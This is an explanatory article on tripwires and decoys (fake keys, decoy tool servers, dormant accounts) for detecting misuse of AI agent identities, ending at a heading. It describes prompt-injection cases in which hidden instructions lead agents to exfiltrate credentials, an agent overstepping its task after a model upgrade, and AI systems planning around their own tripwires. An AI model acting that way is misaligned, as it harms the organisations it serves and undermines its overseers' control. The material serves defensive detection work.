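# Tripwire monitors for misuse of AI identities and permissions: design and limits

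## What a tripwire is and what it protects

A tripwire is a fixed rule that raises an alarm when someone or something touches a chosen object that no legitimate work should touch, such as a fake password in a configuration file or an administrator account that nobody uses. It raises the alarm whatever the reason for the touch. System administrators have set such alarms for human intruders since the early 1990s, and some security practitioners now recommend them for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. In that setting, the alarm protects the agent's identity and everything that identity can access.

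### How an agent gets an identity

An agent identity is the account, key or token that an agent acts under and that other systems use to recognise it. An agent gets its authority either from a user, who delegates some of their own, or from an organisation, which issues an identity to the agent itself (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 2026).

The crudest credential is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to another program. Anyone who holds the string can use it, so the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, stresses this weakness. A delegated token is more specific. The user approves access, usually through a standard called OAuth, and the token lets the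 agent act for the user within a stated scope. But a scope such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or the permitted content, so an agent given a token to send one weekly report can also use it to send any other email.

Many agents run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton (2026), describes a good service account as one with a single purpose and the least privilege that purpose needs. Service accounts are usually set up less carefully. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers create long-lived credentials for these accounts, embed them in configuration files and attach standing permissions that nobody reviews afterwards. Agents make this worse because they choose their actions at runtime, based on inputs the developer never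 saw, and can pass work to other agents.

Commercial systems mix these forms. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra, an agent can obtain a token as itself, on behalf of a user, or through a user account of its own, according to the security firm Compass Security. The login credentials are stored in a shared "blueprint", while each agent has its own permissions, so stealing one blueprint's credentials may expose every agent made from it. According to Microsoft's documentation, Entra allows every token request an agent makes unless the customer has written at least one policy that blocks unapproved agents.

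### Why permissions exceed the task

Permissions are what an identity is technically able to do. Parkinson and colleagues show how they can exceed what a task needs, using the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site. If the user logs it in with a classic access token of the broad "repo" type, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools, and only in that repository.

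A narrower token would have covered that job. But the next job may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after may involve a different repository. Anyone who grants permissions in advance has to cover all of these jobs. The alternative is to grant permissions one at a time, but people tire of constant requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

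They also quote figures on excess permissions. In one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and in an academic survey of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but in a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios, 6 chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases where a weaker one would have worked. So an agent with excess permissions will sometimes use them even when no one has attacked it.

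The standard advice is to reduce an agent's excess permissions. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner, an explicit purpose and roles fitted to the task. A survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), describes short-lived identities that exist for a single task or session. These measures help, but a general-purpose agent will still have more permissions than it needs at most moments, because nobody can list its tasks in advance. A tripwire monitors the use of those extra permissions. It can report when the identity is used for something that access control allows but the agent has no reason to do.

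### Four cases behind one alarm

A trip (one triggering of a tripwire) shows the defender which object was touched, when, and usually under which identity, but not who was acting. At least four situations can produce the same alarm.

Someone may have stolen the identity. Valenzuela, in *The Agent Identity Problem*, lists the common methods: malware that collects saved tokens, fake login pages that relay the real login, and abuse of the device authorisation procedure. A thief who has the token needs no password and faces no second check. Agents are also unusually easy to copy. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a key, a software container or a set of model weights can exist in any number of cryptographically identical copies. The real agent may keep working normally while the thief uses its identity. One countermeasure is a token that requires a fresh signature from a private key at every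 use, so a thief can't use it without also stealing the key.

In a hijacking, by contrast, the genuine agent is using its own identity, but it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads. This is called prompt injection. In Valenzuela's example, an agent is asked to summarise a vendor's contract that contains invisible instructions to collect the credentials it can see and send them to a web address. The agent follows them and gives the user a clean summary. He demonstrates the attack live and stresses that the logs look ordinary afterwards. Every login check passes because the token is valid and has the right scopes. The agent is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its real authority on the wrong target.

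The agent may also overstep on its own. Clinton describes a mild case at Anthropic, which ran an agent to help with security incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a document. In November 2025 the team replaced the underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident the agent found the cause, noted that no human had arrived yet, and asked a second agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. The agent exceeded its task but not its permissions, because it was allowed to post in Slack. A tripwire would have reported this only if someone had set one for that specific action. This is one company's account of one event, but it shows that overstepping can begin with a model upgrade, without new tools or permissions.

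Finally, the intruder may be an AI agent from outside, with no identity in the organisation until it takes one. In a security note for July 2026, Microsoft mentions what it calls the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack, which the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER. Microsoft had seen AI-orchestrated intrusions with some of the same elements, and the attackers consistently got in through an internet-exposed service running software with known flaws. Microsoft also reports that two advanced models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, each completed a 32-step attack on an emulated company network without human help. That network had no defenders, so the result is evidence of attacking skill but not of how such an attacker would fare among decoys.

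The cases overlap in practice. An outside AI agent that has stolen an inside agent's token belongs to two of them.

### Tripwires and monitors that judge behaviour

The main alternative to a tripwire is a monitor that learns what is normal and flags departures from it: an unusual volume of requests, a new destination, a strange order of calls. Valenzuela recommends both for agents but concedes that this kind of monitoring suits them badly. People keep schedules and service accounts repeat one function, but an agent's ordinary work varies from task to task. A tripwire assumes only that normal work doesn't touch it, so a hijacked agent that does touch it sets off the alarm even with a valid token and a familiar network address. However, a tripwire detects nothing else. An agent that mails out a real customer list it has permission to read touches no tripwire, though a behaviour monitor might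 notice. Valenzuela calls contact with a planted token "an unambiguous indicator of compromise or scope violation". That is too strong if it means the alarm shows what happened, since any of the four cases could have set it off, and so could a harmless touch.

### From trap files to AI containment

The name comes from Tripwire, a program for Unix, the operating system of most shared computers in the early 1990s. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released it on 2 November 1992, after a series of break-ins had left administrators searching for back doors left by intruders. The program calculates and stores a fingerprint of each file on a list, a short value that depends on the file's whole contents. It recalculates the fingerprints later, typically once a day, and reports any mismatch. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes two difficulties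 that still apply. Most files change for good reasons, so a tool that reports every change makes the important one hard to find. An intruder who can edit the stored fingerprints can also defeat the scheme, so Kim and Spafford favoured keeping them on read-only media.

The Tripwire program got its name from a different use, which its creators mention only in passing. An administrator could set up "trap files" that nobody had any reason to open. Reading one would update its access time and reveal the snooping. A trap file is a decoy, a fake object planted so that only someone who should not be there will touch it. Today's tripwires for agents resemble the trap file more than the fingerprint check.

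A honeypot is a decoy system or service. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, credits the concept to Cliff Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg* and Bill Cheswick's paper *An Evening with Berferd*. On 21 February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros asked on a mailing list why only machines and networks should serve as bait when accounts and documents could too, and he proposed the word "honeytokens" for such decoy data. Spitzner replied in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* (2003) that he had never thought of it. He published his own article on honeytokens on 17 July, according to the updated version, Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003). A contributor to the news site Slashdot, martyros, repeated one of the article's examples in *Honeytokens*. A hospital adds a record for a patient named John F. Kennedy, and since no such patient exists, nobody on the staff has a reason to open it. For AI agents, a honeytoken is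 most often a fake credential.

Honeypots were attractive because they produced few alerts. In *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner suggested that where other detection tools might produce 5,000 alerts a day, a honeypot in the same place might produce 5 or 10. He gave these numbers as an illustration and had not measured them.

Ten years later Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, moved the decoy inside the real account. Their system stores scrambled versions of *k* passwords for each user, only one of them genuine, and they recommend *k* = 20. A thief who steals the file and unscrambles all 20 still has to guess which to use, and a login with any of the 19 false ones sets off an alarm. A separate, hardened server stores only the position of the genuine password, a number from 1 to 20, so breaking into that server alone doesn't let anyone log in.

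The quality of the decoys in this design can be measured exactly by ε, the highest probability with which any attacker who guesses can pick the genuine password. The chance of catching an attacker who guesses is at least 1 − ε. If the decoys are perfectly convincing, ε = 1/*k*, so with 20 passwords the attacker succeeds 5% of the time and sets off the alarm 95% of the time. If the attacker can pick the genuine password half the time, the guarantee falls to 50%, however many decoys the file contains. Juels and Rivest thought that even a 25% chance of detection could expose large-scale use of a stolen file, because an attacker who tries many accounts risks detection on each one.

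The idea reached AI safety through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which proposed tripwires that would shut down a dangerous system. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, developed the proposal for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level ability at most mental tasks, under test in a sealed laboratory environment. They divide tripwires into two kinds. Semantic tripwires concern the contents of the system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. Technical tripwires concern only how the program runs, for instance whether it has modified itself. They advised researchers to work on the technical kind, since nobody could yet specify what the thoughts of a future system would look like from inside. (Current models write out much of their reasoning, and it was in such traces that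 Anthropic's staff later read why the incident agent had asked for a fix.)

The guidelines use "tripwire" for more than a rule about touching objects. A semantic tripwire has to judge intent, so it belongs with the behaviour monitors, while a decoy credential falls on the technical side. The guidelines suggest that research on honeypots could help in building fake escape routes with alarms on them. They contain no experiments, but two of the concerns they raise apply directly to agents in ordinary companies. A system that can read about its own tripwires can plan around them, and developers who see what look like false alarms may ignore the tripwires or switch them off.

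### Four measures

How much those worries matter depends on how often tripwires catch misuse and how often they go off when there is none. The table uses invented numbers for 100 runs of an agent, where a run is one task from start to finish. Some kind of misuse occurs in 10 of them.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with misuse | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 3 | 87 | 90 |
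| All runs | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The *detection rate* is the share of real misuse cases in which at least one tripwire fires and the alarm reaches someone. Here it is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If the agent touched a decoy in one of the other four runs but the log entry never reached anyone, that run still counts as a miss.

The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless runs that trigger a tripwire, here 3 out of 90, or about 3%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that turn out to be real misuse, here 6 out of 9, or 67%. Although the false alarm rate is low, a third of the alarms that someone has to answer are false, which is a serious problem for that person.

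*Latency* is the time from the touch to the alarm or, where stated, to the enforced cut-off. It is not in the table because it differs for each alarm. For example, an agent uses a fake key at 14:00:00, the alarm reaches the security team at 14:00:40, and the agent loses its access at 14:03:00. The latency is 40 seconds to the alarm and three minutes to the cut-off, and the agent can keep working until the cut-off.

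## Where tripwires are placed

All four measures depend on which objects the defender uses as tripwires. For an AI agent, these are mostly things a program finds while exploring a machine or a cloud account: keys, configuration files, lists of tools, documents, addresses and accounts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) covers several of these in its September 2026 guide to decoys, according to *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026). What counts as a touch varies with the object. A fake key usually raises an alarm when someone uses it, not when they read it, while a file on a monitored server can raise one as soon as someone opens it.

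### Fake cloud keys

A decoy key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, is a real key that has no legitimate use. GitGuardian, which sells these decoys, called honeytokens, issues them from its own AWS account, where AWS logs every request made with them, as the company explains in Help Net Security's *Product showcase*. Thinkst offers similar keys through a free service, Canarytokens. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, suggests putting a key in a file such as `credentials.legacy`, or in a fake "backup" profile inside the real credentials file. The key can also go in an unused setting on a cloud function.

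Using the key triggers an alert that gives the time and source of the request. GitGuardian says its alerts also name the machine and the file that held the key. There is no alert if a thief copies the key but never tries it, or if an agent reads the whole credentials file and does nothing more, though a check on the model's own input and output might catch the reading. According to Zeltser, Thinkst's AWS alerts can arrive 2 to 30 minutes late because they pass through AWS's logs first.

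A newer tool, Snare, is meant to shorten that wait. According to the essay *Honeypots for AI Agents*, it plants 18 types of fake credential, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AWS decoy runs a small command on the local machine when a program requests the credential, before any request reaches Amazon. An agent that only prints the file would presumably not trigger the command. Snare also marks an alert "Likely AI agent" if the request comes from cloud infrastructure, but this is weak evidence because anyone can rent a cloud server and many agents run on laptops.

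GitGuardian's current honeytokens are all AWS keys. Other kinds of key are harder to fake. A decoy login for a package registry, for example, needs a service that recognises any attempt to use it and traces the attempt to one customer and one machine. GitGuardian says it is still building this.

### The decoy tool server

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server lists its tools and an agent calls them. The agent's configuration file contains a name and an address for each server, so an intruder who reads the file learns which services the machine can reach. In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, Zeltser adds one false entry called "vault" to this file. Its address leads to a small program, hosted outside the machine, that imitates a real MCP server.

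The program sends an alert when a client connects, when it asks which tools are available, and when it calls one. On connecting, the client gets a plausible product name and version number. The tool list has two entries, `secrets_vault_read` and `production_db_query`. Zeltser chose these names because they sound like internal services, whereas a bare "query" would look like bait. The first tool returns a fake AWS key. The second returns the error message "Access denied. Incident logged.", and the program does log the call. If the fake key is a honeytoken, using it later raises another alarm.

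Alerts for the first two steps contain the client's network address and the software name it reports. An alert for a tool call adds the tool and the arguments. In Zeltser's example, the argument is a database query for every user whose email address contains "@admin", so the defender learns what the caller was looking for. He treats a request for the tool list as a sign of scouting and a call as a sign of intent. The distinction is useful, but MCP clients normally request the list as soon as they connect, so the request may reveal little more than the connection did. A call also doesn't identify the caller, because a whole office may share one network address and a client can report any software name. The arguments come from the attacker and may contain an injection, so Zeltser advises cleaning them before forwarding them to Slack or anywhere else.

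The owner's agent reads the same configuration file, so unless someone prevents it, the agent will connect to the decoy and set off the alarm in every session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the owner can add "vault" to a list of disabled servers. This stops the false alarms but makes the decoy much less likely to catch a hijacked agent, which would now have to read the file and contact the address in some other way, such as with a shell command. The disabled entry therefore mainly catches an intruder who is already on the machine.

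The alternative is to leave the decoy server enabled and count only calls as touches. The fake tools then appear in the list that the model receives on every run, and any agent may call one, whether it is hijacked, overstepping or honest.

Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a more active honeypot that the company sells, called Agent Provocateur. This web server greets a visiting agent, offers to help with its objective and then asks it questions, such as which systems it plans to attack next. The agent's reply counts as touching the tripwire. The answers aren't reliable, and in one of Thinkst's own examples the agent gave an identifying key it had made up. The exchange is still good evidence that something is exploring the network.

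### Files, hostnames and web addresses

A document can serve as a tripwire in two ways. It can contain a link that Word or a PDF reader loads on opening, which sends the alert. Zeltser suggests names such as `budget-final.docx`. The link works well against a person using a word processor, but an agent may extract the text without loading it and so trigger no alert. Alternatively, the document can contain no link, and the file server can report every access. CISA's guide gives the example of a bogus `Project_Metrics.xlsx` on a monitored shared drive. This method also detects programs that only read the text, and the server's log normally shows which account opened the file. It can't detect someone who reads a copy elsewhere, and it also reports backup and indexing programs unless the defender excludes them.

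A defender can also plant a fake hostname by inventing a machine name, unique to one configuration file, and writing it there as the address of a database. Any program that tries to connect must first look up the name, and the lookup raises the alarm, but reading the file alone does not. The name in the alert identifies the file, but the source listed is often the network's lookup server, not the machine that started the lookup.

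Web addresses are the easiest tripwires to plant and, according to Zeltser, the most prone to false alarms. He suggests putting them in a project's README file, an internal wiki or an agent's instruction files, labelled as an admin dashboard. But people click on links, and build servers and search indexers fetch any address they find. A defender can reduce false alarms by requiring more than a visit to trigger an alert. Zeltser's fake admin page sends its alert only when someone submits the login form. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents on challenges that contain planted traps, detects honeytokens in a request's path, parameters, headers or cookies. If a planted value turns up in a later request, the visitor has probably taken it from the page and used it, which is stronger evidence than loading the page.

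### Dormant accounts

A tripwire can be an alarm on any login attempt or action under a real account or role that nobody should be using. Candidates include the emergency administrator account that many organisations keep for when the normal login system fails, and powerful cloud roles left over from old projects that nobody has used for months. CISA's guide includes a similar alert for whenever PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, starts on the computer of someone who has no need for it.

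An alert from a cloud role can be especially informative because the log may name the identity that tried to assume the role. If that identity belongs to a coding agent, the defender knows which agent to investigate. The tripwire misses intruders who already have enough access without the role, and it also goes off during real emergencies and drills.

The main drawback of using an emergency account as a tripwire is that its permissions are real, so an intruder who logs in can use them until someone cuts off access. It is better to delete unneeded roles than to monitor them, and a fake account with a tempting name and no permissions can take their place. In June 2021, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, spent a week testing decoys with a small nonprofit. FDD (2021) concluded that any activity on a decoy account indicates a breach. This is nearly true of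 a fake account, but an emergency account also has legitimate uses.

### Rules for a usable wire

Zorz reports that CISA asks for tripwires that reflect how intruders behave, stand apart from normal activity, suit the organisation's existing monitoring, and come with a response procedure. The second requirement is the hardest to meet for AI agents. For example, an agent asked to clean up old credentials has a good reason to open a decoy file named `credentials.legacy`. *Honeypots for AI Agents* warns that a developer on a shared workstation may also find a planted key and use it for a real task, and recommends placing decoys in environments that only agents use.

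The object must also look real, though sources differ on how much effort this deserves. TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception* notes that a decoy that doesn't fit its surroundings looks artificial, but one that copies real systems too closely can reveal how the organisation names and arranges them. Researchers have catalogued the recognisable features of Thinkst's hosted tokens, so Zeltser recommends that defenders with a lot at stake run the service themselves. GitGuardian argues that elaborate camouflage matters less than most people suppose, because malware collects credentials indiscriminately. That is plausible for malware that grabs everything, but less safe to assume for an AI agent, which can read the neighbouring files and notice that no program refers to the "backup" key.

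Each decoy should be unique. If 200 laptops hold the same fake key, its use reveals only that one of them has a problem, whereas a different key on each would identify the laptop. This is harder with agents because operators often start many copies from one stored image. A decoy stored in the image ends up in every copy, so a trip identifies only the image. Generating the decoy when each agent starts solves this by tying the key to a single run.

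Someone also has to check that the decoy is still there. GitGuardian, which sells a product that automatically replaces deleted decoys, says that a decoy that disappears unnoticed after three months is worse than none because the team believes it is still protected. The company has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound, because a missing decoy raises no alerts and so looks the same as one nobody has touched. Defenders can tell the difference by periodically touching the decoy on purpose, which also shows whether the alert still reaches anyone.

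Finally, the decoy must not give an intruder a way in. CISA warns that attackers could exploit a badly designed decoy to reach real systems. Supporting equipment can create the same risk. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), an experiment with decoys and AI attackers, found a flaw that could have let its own monitoring hub relay requests to other internal machines. The defender must also keep the list of decoys where agents can't read it.

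### On the route or beside it

CISA recommends putting decoys near resources that an intruder would value, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*. But an intruder may miss a nearby decoy if it isn't on the route they take to the resource. Suppose a server has a diagnostic page that leaks a working key, and the defender plants a fake key in a backup file on the same server. An intruder who opens the diagnostic page first gets the working key and has no reason to look at the backup. In Ghifiardi's experiment, an AI attacker skipped the decoys in this way.

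To put the decoy on the intruder's route, the defender removes the leak and has the diagnostic page return the fake key instead. Anyone who looks there then finds only the decoy. Juels and Rivest's false passwords are on the thief's route in the same way. The drawback is that before the decoy can reveal who came looking, the defender must find and fix the weakness, which is a large part of ordinary security work.

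An easier method is to leave clues that lead to the decoy, such as a saved connection, a line in a configuration file or a mention in a document. CISA calls these breadcrumbs. Thinkst gives customers a text file describing its decoy service to leave on an open shared drive or an internal wiki, and says that agents that find the file tend to investigate. Even with breadcrumbs, an intruder with a working key can ignore the decoy.

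Whether a decoy is on the route also depends on how the intruder works. GitGuardian gives the example of Shai-Hulud, malware that searched the whole disk for anything resembling a credential and tested what it found, so a fake key anywhere on the disk would be on its route. An agent pursuing one goal, by contrast, stops searching once it succeeds. An agent whose permissions have just failed will probably look where credentials are normally stored, so the standard credentials file is a good place for a tripwire. A non-standard folder is a poor place unless the agent's tools use it.

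### Five wires for a coding agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs in one repository. For each task, the agent works in a new container, which is an isolated environment. Its cloud role lets it read test logs and deploy to a test system. The role also lets it read every entry in the company's secrets store, which is more than the job requires. Three tool servers connect the agent to the code-hosting site, the issue tracker and the documentation.

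The company places a fake AWS key in the container's credentials file, which the agent doesn't need because its access comes from its role. It also adds a disabled decoy server named "vault" to the tool configuration, a fake hostname to an old database file in the repository, and a fake entry called `prod-payments-key` to the secrets store. The fifth tripwire is the company's real emergency administrator role, and any attempt to assume it triggers an alarm. The agent's role has no permission to assume it, but the log records failed attempts too.

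| Wire and touch | Stolen identity | Hijacked agent | Agent oversteps | Outside AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake key: someone uses it | Only if the thief also copied the container's files | Yes, if the agent or attacker tries the key | Yes, if the agent tries it after its own role fails | Yes, if it gets into the container and tries the key |
| Decoy server: someone connects | Only if the thief also copied the configuration | Only if the agent gets around its settings | Unlikely, for the same reason | Yes, if it reads the configuration and connects |
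| Fake hostname: someone looks it up | Yes, if the thief copies the repository and tries the database | Yes, if the instructions lead to the database | Yes, but it may be honest debugging | Yes, if it obtains the repository and tries the database |
| Fake secret: someone reads it | Yes, if the thief explores the store | Yes, if the instructions ask for secrets | Yes, if the agent searches for more access | Only after it takes a cloud identity |
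| Emergency role: someone tries to take it on | Yes, if the thief seeks more power | Yes, if the instructions ask for it | Yes, if the agent seeks more power | Only after it takes a cloud identity |

Every "yes" in the table depends on what the intruder does next, and none is a measured rate. Suppose a thief steals only the token for the agent's cloud role and uses it from another computer. The thief never sees the container, so they won't encounter the fake key or the decoy server. Only the tripwires in the cloud account can catch this theft. If someone reads the fake secret there, the log records the role and the source address. An outside address would suggest theft, while the container's own address would suggest that the agent read the secret.

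Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a bug report telling the agent to copy any credentials it can find into a public comment. The agent reads the credentials file and posts the fake key, which triggers an alert only when the attacker tries to use it. Because the company generated that key for this one container, it can trace the alert to the task and then to the bug report. If the instructions had asked for the repository's source code instead, the agent could have posted it without triggering a tripwire, because reading the code and posting comments are both part of its job.

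An agent might overstep after a deployment fails. It looks for another way to log in, finds the "backup" profile and tries it. The alert looks much like the one from the hijacking, so the company has to read the record of the run to tell the two apart.

### Why decoys have stayed a minority practice

None of the five wires is technically difficult, but Zorz writes that decoys have long been limited to well-resourced security teams. GitGuardian attributes this to planting decoys by hand, which it says does not scale beyond a handful of important systems. Someone has to choose each decoy, place it and replace it whenever a colleague reinstalls the machine. Someone must also be ready to respond to alerts. According to Dark Reading's *How to use cyber deception to counter an evolving and advanced threat landscape*, the alerts become useless without proper staffing, and decoys are inappropriate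 even for a large company if it has no dedicated team. A director at the security firm Sysdig likewise says in ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* that decoys best suit organisations with mature security programmes.

CISA's guide, by contrast, is an introduction to decoys for small and medium-sized organisations, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*. CISA rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high, and tells organisations to reuse security tools they already own. The disagreement arises partly because people mean different kinds of decoy. A fake key needs far less attention than a fake server built to keep an intruder busy, though someone still has to answer the key's alerts.

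Decoys are also hard to justify in a budget, because a decoy that nobody has touched for a year gives a manager little to report. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran a pilot with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. The NCSC found that results were not always easy to measure, that suppliers used inconsistent terms, and that impartial advice and real case studies were often missing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

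People who think AI will change this cite speed first. Malware that tests stolen keys within seconds leaves no time for a slow investigation, so an alarm on first use becomes more valuable. They also argue that AI attackers are unusually likely to take bait, and the evidence for this comes from companies that sell security products. Thinkst says that agents set off its decoys 100% of the time on its internal test networks, but its announcement doesn't give the number of runs or describe the networks. Tracebit, another decoy company, tested agents built on five models in an imitation corporate AWS account, and the decoy alerts went off in all cases, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). However, Tracebit had told the agents to explore the account, and an agent that explores will touch more of it than one that goes straight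 to a known target.

Sysdig's evidence comes from real attackers. The company left a file in a vulnerable container with text instructing any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. A company strategist told Mascellino that every AI-driven attacker Sysdig tracked repeated the marker, while a human attacker opened the file twice, recognised the bait and moved on. Because the bait was an instruction to the model, the result shows that those agents followed planted text, but not that they would try a planted key.

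Decoys have also become easier to plant. Since June 2026, GitGuardian's customers have been able to place them on thousands of laptops through their existing device-management software. Zeltser suggests asking an AI coding assistant to set up a fake admin page.

The change may not last, partly because decoys compete for security teams' attention with other work. AI also gives these teams more software flaws to fix and more agent identities to manage. CISA's guide is voluntary. Attackers can adapt too, and a source in ITPro's article says that tools for detecting decoys automatically are already in use. A company that runs its own agents also has many more programs moving through its systems, any of which may touch a decoy by accident.

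The case for expecting wider use is stronger for honeytokens than for honeypots, because automation removes much of the work of planting and replacing fake keys. Honeytokens will probably spread as a feature of products that companies already use. Automation is much less help to the person who receives the alert and has to decide whether to stop an agent mid-task.

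## From the touch to the cut-off: how long it takes

Deciding whether to stop an agent is only one of several delays. The latency from touch to cut-off, *L*, is the sum of five parts:

*L* = *r* + *d* + *m* + *a* + *w*

- *r* is the time until some system records the touch.
- *d* is the time until that record reaches the program that checks it.
- *m* is the time the program needs to match the record against its rule.
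- *a* is the time until the alarm reaches whoever, or whatever, is supposed to act on it.
- *w* is the time until the intruder's requests actually fail, including any time a person spends deciding.

In the example of the fake key used at 14:00:00, the first four parts took 40 seconds in total, and *w* took another 2 minutes 20 seconds.

A tripwire prevents harm only if *L* < *T*, where *T* is the time from the touch to the damage. Because *T* is measured from the touch, not the break-in, it depends on where the decoy is. A thief who tries a fake key on arrival may still need an hour to find anything valuable. If the thief copies the customer database before trying the fake key, *T* is negative and even an instant alarm comes too late to prevent the theft.

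Damage can also build up gradually, in which case a late cut-off still limits it. If an intruder starts a ten-minute export one minute after touching a decoy, and the cut-off comes three minutes after the touch, the intruder gets a fifth of the data. A late cut-off doesn't limit the damage from an email or a bank transfer, which happens all at once.

### Fast rules and slow logs

Matching takes almost no time because the program only compares one value in the record, such as a key's identifier or an account name, with a short list of decoys. By contrast, a monitor that looks for an unusual volume of requests has to wait until enough requests have accumulated.

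Delivery can take much longer. A cloud provider collects log records from many servers and typically sends them on in batches. The record of a touch waits for its batch to close, and then for the checking program to look for new batches. As a hypothetical example, if a batch closes every five minutes and the program checks every two, the record waits up to seven minutes, or three and a half on average, plus transfer time.

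Zeltser gives a similar figure, 2 to 30 minutes, for Thinkst's decoy AWS keys. The wide range is itself a problem, because a defender who relies on the alert has to plan for the full 30 minutes.

Three of the five tripwires around the company's coding agent depend on a cloud log: the fake AWS key, the fake entry in the secrets store and the emergency role. The decoy tool server sends its own alert, and whoever runs the name server for the fake hostname can see the lookup directly, so neither has to wait for a batch of log entries. Snare's decoy also avoids the wait, because it runs a command on the local machine. However, an intruder who controls that machine may be able to block the message, whereas they can't stop Amazon from logging a request made with the key. A defender can use the local alert for speed and keep the log as a backup.

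Once the rule has matched, a message to a chat channel or a phone normally arrives within seconds. But if a person has to read it and act, *w* can become the longest part. In an extreme example, more than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article that the company sponsored. Many of the owners may never have heard about the leak, so this figure doesn't measure how slowly people respond to alarms. But even an owner who knows has a reason to hesitate, because revoking the credential could break other applications that depend on it. GitGuardian argues that a process built on a ticket queue and a weekly maintenance slot will always be slower than an agent.

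Withdrawing access may also take time to take effect. Some services accept any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. These services will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Short-lived tokens limit this delay. Another solution is to send every request through a gateway that checks each one against a list of blocked clients.

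### A third of a second in a laboratory

In November 2026, Ghifiardi used a gateway of this kind to measure the time from a honeypot login to a refused request. The test ran on one small Google Cloud virtual machine, with an internal network that outsiders couldn't reach. The gateway sat in front of a mock service holding invented records. A honeypot beside it ran OpenCanary, Thinkst's open-source decoy software, and offered a fake login. A small program called an adapter turned the honeypot's alerts into instructions for the gateway.

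A script ran the steps in a fixed order. It gave the attacking client a valid access token, which the gateway accepted before the alarm. If the gateway later refused the same token, the cause had to be the alarm, not a bad credential.

The attacking client then logged in to the honeypot. OpenCanary recorded the login and alerted the adapter, which accepts alerts only from the honeypot's address. The adapter removed sensitive details from the alert, signed it with a secret generated for that run, and sent it to the gateway. The gateway checked the signature and blocked the client.

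| Time (UTC) | Event | After the logged login |
|---|---|---|
| 08:14:17.957 | OpenCanary logs the login | – |
| 08:14:17.970 | The gateway revokes the client's access | 13 ms |
| 08:14:18.046 | The gateway refuses the client's export request | 89 ms |

The upper bound, measured from the start of the login to the first refusal that the script observed, was 303 milliseconds. This is longer than the 89 milliseconds in the table because it also includes the login attempt and the script's overhead. After the revocation, the gateway served all 100 requests from a separate legitimate client.

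The signature matters because an attacker who could forge an alert could use it to cut off a legitimate client. The gateway therefore rejects alerts with an invalid signature, alerts it has already processed and alerts more than 30 seconds old. In the test, it rejected an alert with an invalid signature and a repeated alert, and the attacker's attempt to pose as the honeypot also failed. After the revocation, the attacking client tried and failed to get around the block with a faked address in its request header.

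An earlier version of the gateway passed the same 14 checks with an upper bound of 266 milliseconds. Ghifiardi calls the two figures single observations rather than a distribution, so they can't show how slow a bad case might be. The study also included no load tests or realistic mix of ordinary traffic.

The chain was fast largely because the honeypot, the adapter and the gateway shared one machine, no cloud log came between them, and nobody had to approve the block. The 13 milliseconds therefore cover delivery, matching, the alarm and the revocation together. This is good evidence that signing and enforcement need not add much latency. A company whose alerts come through a cloud log would still have to wait for the log. It might also have to relax the 30-second limit, depending on whether an alert's age counts from the touch or from the signature.

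Time also passes before the touch. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, which used language models as attackers, three agents used a planted key 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the gateway had served it to them. The gateway blocked each agent when it first used the key, but had no alarm for when an agent read it. For a company's own agents, an inference hook, which checks a model's input or output as it runs, might shorten this delay.

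### Five minutes to the data

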